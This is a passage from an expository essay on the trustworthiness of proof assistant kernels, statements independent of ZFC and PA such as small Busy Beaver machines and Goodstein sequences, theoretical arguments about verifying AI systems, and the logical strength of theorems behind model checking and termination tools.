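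The axiom list has two weaknesses. A malicious program inside a Lean file can interfere with what Lean reports, and a false assumption may be part of the theorem instead of a separate axiom. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. An early version assumed that no number below N is a period, but did not exclude 0. Under the library's definition, 0 is a period of every word, so no word satisfied the assumptions and the theorem was trivially true, although its axiom list would have looked normal.

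Comparator deals with interference. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement to prove. Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts an exported copy of it. *Lean Eval*, a leanprover benchmark built on comparator, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission, so a prover can't weaken the statement or add an axiom unnoticed. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not consider comparator a defence against the apply? bug. This seems too pessimistic, because a tool that searches an exported proof for a named theorem should detect that the theorem is missing.

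Comparator cannot correct a wrong trusted statement, such as the early CombiBench one. It also relies on a kernel, so by itself it would have accepted the Collatz "disproof".

### Smaller kernels and simpler logics

The bugs in the table are programming errors, but the choice of logic may affect how many such errors people make. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks dependent type theory requires too much of its kernel. *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026) contrasts it with the design of LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. LCF is written in ML, a programming language that can protect a data type from outside code. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected type, and only the inference rules can produce a theorem, so other code has to call them to make one. Isabelle and HOL Light still work this way. They don't need to keep a proof once they have the theorem,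 whereas Lean and Rocq build each proof as an object that the kernel then checks.

A kernel for higher-order logic can be very small; a Hacker News commenter puts HOL Light's at about 500 lines. Lean's kernel has to do much more, including the equality test involved in one of Selsam's bugs. Paulson explains that dependent types make this test unavoidable. If T(n) is a type for each number n, the kernel must check whether T(2 + 2) and T(4) are the same type before it can accept an object of one where a proof requires an object of the other.

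Inductive types show the difference most clearly. Isabelle/HOL also has trees whose branches are lists of trees, but it builds them entirely from definitions, outside the kernel, as Berghofer and Wenzel describe in *Inductive datatypes in HOL*. If the code that builds them omits a parameter, the kernel rejects the next step and the user sees an error message. In Lean, the same kind of mistake produced a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

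The 2026 record gives Paulson some support. Outside the runtime, the table lists seven bugs. Five involve nested types, universe levels, equality by computation or reading data out of proofs, and a kernel for higher-order logic handles none of these. Stérin found seven proofs of False in Rocq, which has a similarly rich logic.

But a small kernel is not the whole of what an Isabelle user trusts. Paulson replied to the Collatz case on his blog, in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, and conceded that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. The best known is one that Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published in 2015. Isabelle let users announce a constant first and define it later, which made the following possible:

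1. Announce a truth value c, without saying yet whether it is true or false.
2. Define a type T whose elements are True and c.
3. Define c as "T has two different elements".

If c is true, then True and c are the same, so T has only one element and c is false. If c is false, T has two elements and c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it followed only links between constants, so it missed this circle, which passes through a type. The bug was in the rules for definitions, not the inference rules. Every proof assistant needs rules for definitions, however simple its logic.

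Comparing bug counts is also risky, because some systems get far more attention than others. As of March, Stérin's search had found no proof of False that Lean's official kernel accepted. By the end of August several were known, and most of the underlying mistakes had presumably been there already. None of the searches described here targeted Isabelle or HOL Light, so the absence of new bugs there is weak evidence. Another commenter on Hacker News makes the same point about older bug counts, and reports finding soundness bugs in major checkers for Metamath, whose rules do little more than replace symbols in strings.

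Paulson is probably right that a simpler logic leads to fewer kernel bugs, although the 2026 record isn't enough to estimate how many fewer. What matters is how complicated the rules are, not how much the axioms prove. Metamath's checkers are among the simplest, even though its main library uses ZFC, which is stronger than higher-order logic.

### Many independent kernels

De Moura, by contrast, thinks the Collatz case shows that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. In the release notes for version 4.32.2, Lean's developers promised to invest in more kernels, testing and safeguards. Later releases added some of the safeguards. For example, the kernel now checks the induction rules it generates.

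In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean kernels, listed 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in x86 assembly language. Several are versions of the same program, so fewer are independent. The site runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean all reject every invalid proof, but some less mature entries still accept a few. Running a second kernel adds little processor time, since the fastest entry checks all of Mathlib in an estimated one minute or so, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

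A second kernel helps most against accidents. If two kernels each accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a million. An attacker can do much better than chance. The Collatz file combined two unrelated bugs, and the same method would work on three kernels if the attacker knew of a bug in each. Users who check other people's proofs therefore need current versions of every kernel they rely on.

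Different programmers can also make the same mistake. Nanoda, which Bailey wrote separately from the official kernel and in another language, still accepted the false proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions. Lean4Lean, a close adaptation of the official kernel, probably did not have that bug but did have the one with phantom parameters. Running both alongside the official kernel would have given better protection than either alone.

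Nobody has fully specified what a Lean kernel should accept. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) asks whether the official kernel is itself the specification, including its odd behaviour, such as failing to recognise some valid proofs. In January, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions, which the official kernel rejects. Accepting them cannot lead to a proof of False, but Bailey added the check so that nanoda would agree with the official kernel. The test site now has about 30 corner cases with no official answer, and the kernels often disagree on them. Each case that the developers settle by copying the official kernel makes the other kernels less independent.

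De Moura and Paulson disagree about storing proofs. De Moura's approach requires it, because a second kernel needs the stored proof to check. Paulson regards stored proofs as a waste of memory and would rather have a proof text that a person can follow. Users of higher-order logic can have both a readable text and a stored proof. HOL Light can record its proofs for another system to check, although the files become very large. The case for storing and rechecking a proof is strong when an AI system wrote it and no human will read it. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

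### Kernels with their own proofs

Instead of adding kernels, one can prove a single kernel correct. Carneiro's Lean4Lean project is attempting this for Lean but is unfinished. According to Lean Kernel Arena's page on Lean4Lean, the checker derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, as it did in July. Completing the proof would have exposed the missing check on phantom parameters, because without it the checker did not follow Lean's rules.

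Even a completed proof would cover only the checker's Lean code. It would not rule out bugs in the Lean runtime that executes this code, such as an overflowing reference counter. It also could not show that Lean's rules are consistent, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, has got further with Rocq. It contains a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic and a Rocq proof that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. The proof assumes that computations on well-typed expressions always finish. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem rules out proving it in Rocq too. MetaRocq also takes the guard checker as given, which is where the propositional extensionality problem of 2013 was.

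Candle, a version of HOL Light, has the most extensive correctness proof. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and the proof covers the kernel, the compiler and the runtime, down to the machine code. It also covers the protection of the "theorem" type, for which users of other LCF-style systems have to trust the programming language. The proof was feasible largely because higher-order logic has so few rules, which is another point in Paulson's favour. Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof", is one of Candle's developers.

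The theorem about Candle assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, much as Benzmüller and Kirchner's consistency proof does. Candle's developers proved the theorem in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light with an unverified kernel. A bug in HOL4 could therefore have let through a false theorem about Candle, but this would mislead users only if Candle also had a bug of the kind the theorem rules out.

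## Programs whose safety or termination a theory cannot prove

Some safe programs have no safety proof in ZFC, and even a flawless kernel can only check proofs that exist. Logicians have written out several of these programs in full. The safety of such a program is a true Π1 claim, and whether anyone can prove it depends on the choice of axioms.

### A pump that searches for a contradiction

Suppose someone adds a routine to the painkiller pump. Once a minute, it takes the next string from a list of all finite strings of symbols and checks whether that string is a valid ZFC proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the pump delivers two doses at once. The claim that the pump never delivers two doses too close together is still Π1, but it is now true exactly when ZFC is consistent.

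If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove this pump safe, because the proof would also establish ZFC's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) concludes that the behaviour of such a program is independent of ZFC. Independence requires more than consistency, as an appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) points out. A consistent but Σ1-unsound ZFC could falsely prove that the search succeeds.

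Lean proves ZFC consistent, so an engineer could prove this pump safe in Lean. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that a small part of Lean is enough, namely two universes of data types and excluded middle, without choice, propositional extensionality or quotients. The theorem is about ZF, but if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC. Isabelle/HOL's logic is too weak to prove ZFC consistent, so the choice of proof assistant matters here, even though the safety claim is Π1.

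The Lean proof isn't very reassuring, though. If Lean's theory is consistent, then so is ZFC, so anyone who doubts ZFC's consistency has at least as much reason to doubt that of Lean's theory. And if the routine searched for a contradiction in Lean's theory instead, Lean could not prove the pump safe. The engineer should avoid the problem by deleting the routine.

### How small such a program can be

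Researchers measure the size of these programs by writing them as Turing machines and counting the states. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols, here 0 and 1, on an endless tape, one cell at a time. At each step it is in one of finitely many states. Each state has one rule for each symbol, which determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, so a machine with 215 states has 430 rules.

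| States | Date | Built by |
|---|---|---|
| 340,943 | 2015 | Adam Yedidia |
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | 2016 or 2017 (accounts differ) | O'Rear |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", with ChatGPT |
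| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The first figure comes from Yedidia's 2015 thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*. Its 7,910-state machine tests a statement about graphs that, according to the logician Harvey Friedman, implies the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which lists most of these records, notes that Friedman's result has no published proof. O'Rear's machine instead searches directly for contradictions and needs fewer states. Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, then removed three more states, partly by changing how the machine encodes pairs of numbers.

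Later designers also simplified the axioms. Wade left out the axiom of regularity, which does not affect whether ZF is consistent. Glazer's machine uses a theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, remarks that the theory seems to have just one axiom scheme. People used AI models to help write the Rocq files that verify the three smallest machines.

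In November 2026, another user used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine. theHigherGeometer reports that it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative set theory. The machine doesn't beat the record for ZFC, because New Foundations is much weaker than ZFC, which can prove it consistent. PA is even weaker than New Foundations, so PA cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the Busy Beaver function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove that Reshetnikov's machine hasn't halted after that many steps and therefore never will. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent, even for a proof as unimaginably long as this one would be.

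The question is settled for machines with up to five states. A proof in Rocq first established that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that contributors completed a Lean version on 25 July. The smallest n for which ZFC fails to determine BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC fails by 20 states and PA by 10.

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding the sixth Busy Beaver number requires settling whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts, a problem much like the Collatz conjecture. Nobody knows the answer, but there may still be a proof in ZFC. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, describes a 744-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Its behaviour was unknown for years. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that volunteers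 certified a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis within a day, so it is now a theorem that the machine runs forever.

### Goodstein sequences

The programs that search for a contradiction have a theory's axioms built into them. But there are also programs about ordinary arithmetic that PA cannot prove halt on every input, such as one that computes the Goodstein sequence of a given number until it reaches zero.

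A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. The next step writes that number in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on until the sequence reaches 0. The sequence starting at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Base replaced by ω |
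|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sequence starts at 4, which is 2², and the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. Then come 41, 60, 83 and 109. The numbers grow for an extremely long time before they fall, and the sequence takes roughly 3 × 2⁴⁰²'⁶⁵³'²¹¹ steps to reach 0, a number with more than 121 million digits.

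Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every one of these sequences ends. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2 and so on, then ω, ω + 1, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. For each number in the sequence, replace the base with ω. The sequence from 4 then gives

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, ω²·2 + ω + 5, ...

Changing the base has no effect on the ordinal, because ω has already replaced the base. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller, even while the numbers in the Goodstein sequence are growing. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the Goodstein sequence must reach 0.

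PA can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, since this is a true Σ1 claim. The claim that it ends for every starting number is Π2, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. Starting at 2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on gives the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can justify induction up to any one of these ordinals, but not up to ε₀, the first ordinal beyond all of them. Growth rates also explain the result, because logicians can extract a bound on a program's running time from any PA proof that it halts on every input, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually exceed every such bound.

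Goodstein's theorem is equivalent, over a weak base theory, to the Σ1-soundness of PA. So anyone who trusts all of PA's termination proofs should also accept the theorem. ZFC, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL can all prove it, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether we can verify that a program computing Goodstein sequences terminates.

Proving that a program for the Laver function always halts might require much stronger axioms. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) gives such a program in only a few lines. The function's first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. Richard Laver's proof that the function has a value for every input assumes I3, a large cardinal axiom far stronger than the theories of Lean or Mizar. FrenzyMath's team also checked in Lean a recent proof by Renrui Qi that, if I3 holds, PA cannot prove that the program always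 halts.

### Adding a timeout

Suppose the pump has a shutdown routine that computes the Goodstein sequence from a number the nurse enters, then cuts the power. It is true that the power eventually goes off whatever number the nurse enters, but PA cannot prove it. This guarantee is also useless, because if the nurse enters 4, the pump will not switch off within a human lifetime.

An engineer can fix both problems with a counter c that starts at 10,000 and drops by one at every step of the calculation. When the sequence ends or c reaches 0, the routine cuts the power. The invariant is

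steps so far + c = 10,000

The invariant holds at the start, and each step preserves it. Since c is never negative, the calculation takes at most 10,000 steps. The claim that the power goes off within 10,000 steps of calculation, plus the few needed to cut the power, is Π1, and primitive recursive arithmetic proves it by an easy induction. The proof doesn't mention Goodstein sequences, so it would work equally well for the Laver function or any other calculation.

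The counter has to count machine steps rather than terms of the sequence, because computing a single term could take far too long. If the sequence starts at 65,536, the second term has more than three trillion digits.

The timeout also changes the program. If the nurse enters 4, the routine now stops before finishing the calculation. That is fine for a routine that only needs to cut the power. In a flight controller, stopping early could leave the aircraft without a command, so the engineer would also have to prove that some fallback action is safe.

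### Proofs that are too long to write

A limit on running time can make an unprovable claim provable, but the proof may be too long to use. Consider a ZFC proof checker that refuses any file longer than n symbols. The claim that it never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 covers only finitely many files, so if it is true, ZFC can prove it. However, Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that if ZFC is consistent, the length of the shortest ZFC proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" shortens the proof to a few lines plus the space needed to write n.

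Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger theory can shorten proofs by more than any computable function. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a short proof of a general version. Let T be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let φ be a statement that T does not prove.

1. Suppose there is a computable limit on how much φ shortens proofs. That is, for some computable function f, every theorem of T with a proof of at most l symbols in T + φ has a proof of at most f(l) symbols in T.
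2. For any statement ψ, the theory T + φ has a short proof of "φ or ψ", because this follows at once from φ. Its length l is easy to calculate.
3. A program could therefore find out whether T proves "φ or ψ" by checking every possible proof of up to f(l) symbols.
4. T proves "φ or ψ" exactly when T + ¬φ proves ψ. So the program would decide which statements T + ¬φ proves.
5. T + ¬φ is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, and no program can decide what such a theory proves. So f does not exist.

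This applies to every axiom that T does not already prove, but the theorems in the argument are artificial combinations of φ with another statement. For claims about programs, the continuum hypothesis can't shorten proofs nearly this much. Gödel's constructible sets can be used to translate any such proof into one that is only moderately longer and does not use the hypothesis.

George Boolos gave a concrete example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It has five premises, where s means "the next one after":

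- f(n, 1) = s1
- f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
- f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
- D holds of 1
- if D holds of x, then D holds of sx

The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5), where 5 stands for ssss1. One can read D(x) as "the system is safe at step x". The first and second premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x. The third premise then makes f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) a tower of x twos, each in the exponent of the one before. At the next level, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

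In first-order logic, which can't quantify over sets or properties, a proof has to apply the last premise again and again. Boolos showed that any such proof in a standard system has more symbols than the value of that tower. His proof in second-order logic, which can quantify over sets and properties, takes only about a page. He defined a "number" as anything that belongs to every set that contains 1 and is closed under s, then proved by induction that f takes numbers to numbers.

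Checkers can handle proofs with tens of millions of lines, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but they will never handle the long proof in this example. Every major proof assistant can express the short proof, so the example is no reason to prefer one to another. The example matters more for automatic tools that reason only in first-order logic from the premises they are given. Such a tool may fail to prove an easy claim because nobody gave it an induction axiom.

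### Arguments that AI systems cannot be verified

Some researchers have used results of this kind to argue that there are fundamental limits to verifying AI. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single interactions. A string x records an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output follows the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan's theorem is that for any sound theory T whose proofs a computer can list, and for every large enough n, T proves no statement of the form

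P(x) and K(x) > n

If T proved that some x has no description shorter than n bits, a program could search T's proofs for the first one of this kind and print the x in it. The program would only need to contain the rules of T and the number n, which takes about log n bits. It would therefore be a description of x much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof.

The theorem is correct, but the argument uses only the second half of the statement, the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity, and adding P(x) makes no difference to this. Certifying an interaction requires only a proof of P(x), so the theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above any fixed complexity.

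For example, suppose a car's policy requires its stopping distance to be shorter than the gap ahead. If x includes a noisy camera image of a million bits, K(x) may be close to a million, and T probably can't prove that it is. But checking the policy only requires comparing two distances, so if the car complied, T can prove it by carrying out the calculation, however complex the image is. Hasan's conclusion could be true for a policy that no algorithm can check, such as "output only programs that never halt", but the reason would be ordinary incompleteness.

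Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which seems like good advice. But if his conclusion applied to driving policies like this one, some of those proofs would not exist.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) addresses a different problem. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Given any program M, one can build another that first runs M and then does something harmful. This new program causes harm if and only if M halts, so a perfect detector of harm could also decide whether any program halts, and no algorithm can do that.

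Like Turing's theorem, this one does not prevent proofs about particular programs, so a gatekeeper can still require a proof of safety before letting a program run. This requirement will exclude some safe programs, including the pump that searches ZFC for contradictions. Engineers can usually accept this, since they can redesign a program until they can prove it safe. Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an agent so that it can be proved safe before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

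An engineer can sometimes prove a system safe even when one of its parts is beyond analysis. Suppose the pump's countdown runs in a separate gate, and another program decides when to request a dose. The gate delivers a dose only if the countdown is at 0. The earlier invariant holds whatever requests arrive, so the other program could be a contradiction searcher or a language model. The engineer would also have to prove that no dose can bypass the gate, and the theorem would cover only the spacing of doses, which is much narrower than "does no harm".

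A large neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on inputs of a fixed size is hard to prove safe because it has far too many possible inputs to check, and because nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough to prove its absence. Undecidability isn't the obstacle, since the number of possible inputs is finite.

Proof checkers seem to be the only known engineering systems with a safety claim that is independent of ZFC, or even of PA. For example, if Lean's theory is consistent and its kernel accepts every valid proof, given enough time and memory, then Lean cannot prove that the kernel never accepts a proof of False. Such a proof would imply Lean's own consistency. For the same reason, Rocq cannot prove the termination assumption behind MetaRocq's checker.

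## The axioms behind model checking, synthesis and termination tools

Engineers often leave the search for a proof to automatic tools. A model checker takes a finite description of a system and checks whether every possible run meets a specification. A synthesis tool builds a controller that meets the specification, and a termination tool looks for a reason a program must halt. A general theorem, usually about infinite runs or infinite trees, guarantees that each tool's answers are right. Some of these theorems need much stronger axioms than the pump's safety claim does. But users can often do without the theorem, because a single answer may come with a certificate that they can check in a very weak theory.

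### Measuring the strength of a theorem

Suppose a theorem follows from an axiom, and a weak base theory can prove neither. If the base theory can also prove that the theorem implies the axiom, no weaker axiom would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* calls the proof from theorem to axiom a reversal, and gives the parallel postulate of Euclidean geometry as an early example. Harvey Friedman started the reverse mathematics programme in the 1970s. Most of it uses second-order arithmetic, where the standard systems differ mainly in their axioms about which sets of numbers exist.

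| System | Sets it provides |
|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Sets that a program can decide (with induction for Σ1 statements) |
| WKL₀ | Also an infinite branch through every infinite tree of yes-or-no choices |
| ACA₀ | Every set definable with quantifiers over numbers |
| ATR₀ | Also the results of repeating such definitions along any well-ordering |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Every set definable with one block of "for all sets" |

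RCA₀ is the usual base theory. The superscript in Π¹₁ means that the definition quantifies over sets, whereas a safety claim in Π1 form quantifies only over numbers. Full second-order arithmetic is stronger than all five systems. ZFC, Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq with excluded middle all contain it, so they can prove the theorems behind these tools.

Steila and Yokoyama (2015), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*, give a reversal that concerns programs directly. A ranking function assigns each state a natural number that falls with every move. They show that WKL₀ is equivalent, over RCA₀, to the claim that a system has a ranking function whenever it has a bound on the length of runs from each state. A special case of their construction shows why RCA₀ is not enough:

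1. For each program m, the system has two states, A and B. If m halts with output 0, the system can move from A through an intermediate state to B. If m halts with output 1, it can move from B to A in the same way.
2. No run has more than two moves, so a bound is easy to give.
3. A ranking function must give A a higher number than B if m outputs 0, and a lower number if m outputs 1.
4. Comparing the two numbers would therefore separate the programs that output 0 from those that output 1. No program can do this for every m, so no program can compute a ranking function.

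The axioms of RCA₀ hold even if only computable sets exist, so RCA₀ cannot prove that this ranking function exists. Ordinary programs don't cause this problem because one can list the possible next states and calculate the longest run.

WKL₀ implies that some noncomputable sets exist, but Friedman showed that primitive recursive arithmetic proves every Π2 statement that WKL₀ proves. These statements include Π1 safety claims and claims that a program halts on every input. An engineer can therefore use infinite trees and a good deal of analysis to prove such a claim, knowing that a proof without them exists, although it may be longer. The result also means that WKL₀, like primitive recursive arithmetic, can prove that a program halts on every input only if some primitive recursive function bounds its running time.

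### Infinite runs and Büchi's theorem

Suppose a new version of the pump remembers a press made during the countdown. The hospital wants to know that in every infinite run, each press is eventually followed by a dose. This claim quantifies over infinite sequences, so it is not in Π1, Σ1 or Π2 form as written.

Model checkers handle such claims with Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read endless sequences of events. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if some way of reading it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. An automaton for violations of the pump's claim needs only two states. It starts in the first, and at any press it may move to the second, which is the accepting state. It can stay there only as long as no dose comes, so it accepts exactly the runs with an unanswered press. The model checker combines this automaton with the model of the pump and searches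 the resulting finite graph for a reachable loop through the accepting state. If there is such a loop, a press can go unanswered forever. If there isn't, the claim holds.

Sometimes the specification is an automaton that accepts the permitted runs, and the tool needs a second automaton that accepts all other runs. J. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that this second automaton always exists. He used this result to find an algorithm that decides whether a sentence about the order of the natural numbers is true when its quantifiers range over numbers and sets of numbers.

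*The logical strength of Büchi's decidability theorem* (Kołodziejczyk, Michalewski and colleagues, 2016) shows that, over RCA₀, the existence of these second automata is equivalent to induction for Σ2 statements. A Σ2 statement has the form "there is a number such that for every number ...", as in "from some minute on, the pump never enters state i again". The existence of the decision algorithm is also equivalent to this induction principle, provided that the nesting of quantifiers has a fixed limit of five or more.

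This induction is needed because proofs about automata refer to the set of states that a run visits infinitely often. For any particular number of states, RCA₀ can go through the possible sets case by case. With two states, for example, the set contains the first, the second or both. But *The strength of the SCT criterion* (Frittaion, Steila and Yokoyama, 2016) shows that a single proof for all numbers of states requires adding exactly Σ2 induction to RCA₀.

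This is a modest requirement, since PA has induction for all arithmetical statements. Büchi's theorem would also remain true if only computable sets existed, and Kołodziejczyk and colleagues describe it as unprovable in RCA₀ "but only barely". Many model checkers don't need the theorem, because they start from a formula and negate it before turning it into an automaton.

### Infinite trees and Rabin's theorem

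The claim "At every moment, the nurse still has a way to stop the pump" is about a tree of possible futures, so a single run can't show whether it is true. The behavior of a controller that reacts to inputs also forms a tree, with a branch for every sequence of inputs. Michael Rabin proved in 1969 that an algorithm can determine whether a sentence about the infinite binary tree is true, provided the sentence quantifies only over the tree's points and sets of points. As a result, many questions about branching-time logics and controller synthesis are decidable.

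The usual proof again requires a complement for every automaton, which it constructs using games between two players, Automaton and Pathfinder. Automaton chooses a transition at the current point of the tree, and Pathfinder chooses whether to go left or right. Every state has a number called its rank, and Automaton wins if the smallest rank that occurs infinitely often is even. Games with this winning condition are called parity games. The original automaton accepts a tree exactly when Automaton has a winning strategy, and the complement accepts it when Pathfinder has one.

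The proof therefore requires that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy. The strategy must also be positional, meaning that each choice depends only on the current position, so that the new automaton can read the strategy as labels on the tree.

Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski (2015), in *How unprovable is Rabin's decidability theorem?*, show that determinacy makes Rabin's theorem much stronger than Büchi's. A system called Π¹₃-CA₀, whose definitions may use three alternating blocks of quantifiers over sets, can prove it. Π¹₂-CA₀, which allows two blocks and is already stronger than the five standard systems, cannot. Their argument shows how a decision algorithm can add logical strength:

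1. Let ψₓ be the sentence "in every parity game on the infinite binary tree with ranks up to x, one player has a positional winning strategy". Rabin's algorithm can decide each of these sentences.
2. Π¹₂-CA₀ proves ψ₀, and proves that ψₓ implies ψₓ₊₁. But it doesn't have the induction principle needed to conclude that ψₓ is true for every x.
3. Suppose Π¹₂-CA₀ also proved that the algorithm is correct. Then "ψₓ is true" would mean the same as "the algorithm answers yes to ψₓ". This is a claim about a computation, for which Π¹₂-CA₀ does have induction, so it would prove ψₓ for every x.
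4. The claim that ψₓ holds for every x implies that Π¹₂-CA₀ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Π¹₂-CA₀ cannot prove it unless it is inconsistent.

All this is still well within second-order arithmetic, so it gives no reason to prefer Lean to Isabelle/HOL.

### Two theorems about termination

Termination tools try to find something that cannot go on decreasing forever. Steila and Yokoyama give this example, where x and y are integers:

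- While x and y are both positive, repeat the following.
- If x > y, replace (x, y) by (y, 2ˣ⁺ʸ).
- Otherwise, subtract 1 from y.

Starting from (3, 2), the loop goes to (2, 32), counts down to (2, 1), jumps to (1, 8) and ends at (1, 0) after 41 steps. Because y sometimes increases, y alone doesn't explain why the loop ends. But after any number of steps, either x or y is lower than before. If the first case of the loop has occurred in between, x is lower, and otherwise only y has changed.

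Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko proved in 2004 that a program terminates if a finite number of relations, none of which can continue forever, together cover every sequence of one or more steps. Covering single steps is not enough, because a program that alternates between (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) lowers x or y at every step but never ends. Over two steps it lowers neither, so the relations "x decreases" and "y decreases" do not cover every sequence.

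The original proof uses Ramsey's theorem for pairs. Suppose the loop ran forever. Label each pair of moments "x" if x is lower at the later moment, and "y" otherwise. Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite set of moments whose pairs all have the same label. One of the variables would then fall infinitely often while remaining positive, which is impossible.

Steila and Yokoyama point out that only neighbouring moments in the infinite set need to have the same label. They prove that, for any fixed number of relations, the termination theorem is equivalent over RCA₀ to this weaker version of Ramsey's theorem. The computer scientist William Gasarch had asked for a natural program whose termination proof requires the full version. Their result shows that none exists.

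It also shows that a primitive recursive function bounds the running time of such a program if primitive recursive functions compute each step and bound the length of any chain of steps in each relation. *Proving termination with transition invariants of height omega* (2014) gives a matching result for relations with ranking functions. In a simple language of loops and conditions, this method can prove termination for exactly the primitive recursive functions.

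Size-change termination, a method that Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram published in 2001, goes further. It can handle the Ackermann function:

- A(0, y) = y + 1
- A(x, 0) = A(x − 1, 1) if x > 0
- A(x, y) = A(x − 1, A(x, y − 1)) if x and y are both positive

The tool records how the inputs change in each recursive call. For the calls that lower x, the record is "x falls", because y may change in any way. For the call A(x, y − 1), the record is "x does not rise, y falls". The tool then combines records until it finds no new ones. Here it finds none, because combining "x falls" with either record gives "x falls", and combining the second record with itself gives the second record. The function passes the test if every record that stays the same when combined with itself contains an input that falls. Both records meet this condition, so the Ackermann function passes.

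RCA₀ can carry out this test, but it cannot prove that the function terminates on every input, because the function outgrows every primitive recursive function. A(3, 3) is 61, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. *The strength of SCT soundness* (Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues, 2017) proves that, over RCA₀, the claim that every program that passes the test terminates is equivalent to saying that no sequence of ordinals below ω^(ω^ω) decreases forever. PA can justify induction up to this ordinal, which is far smaller than the one involved in Goodstein sequences.

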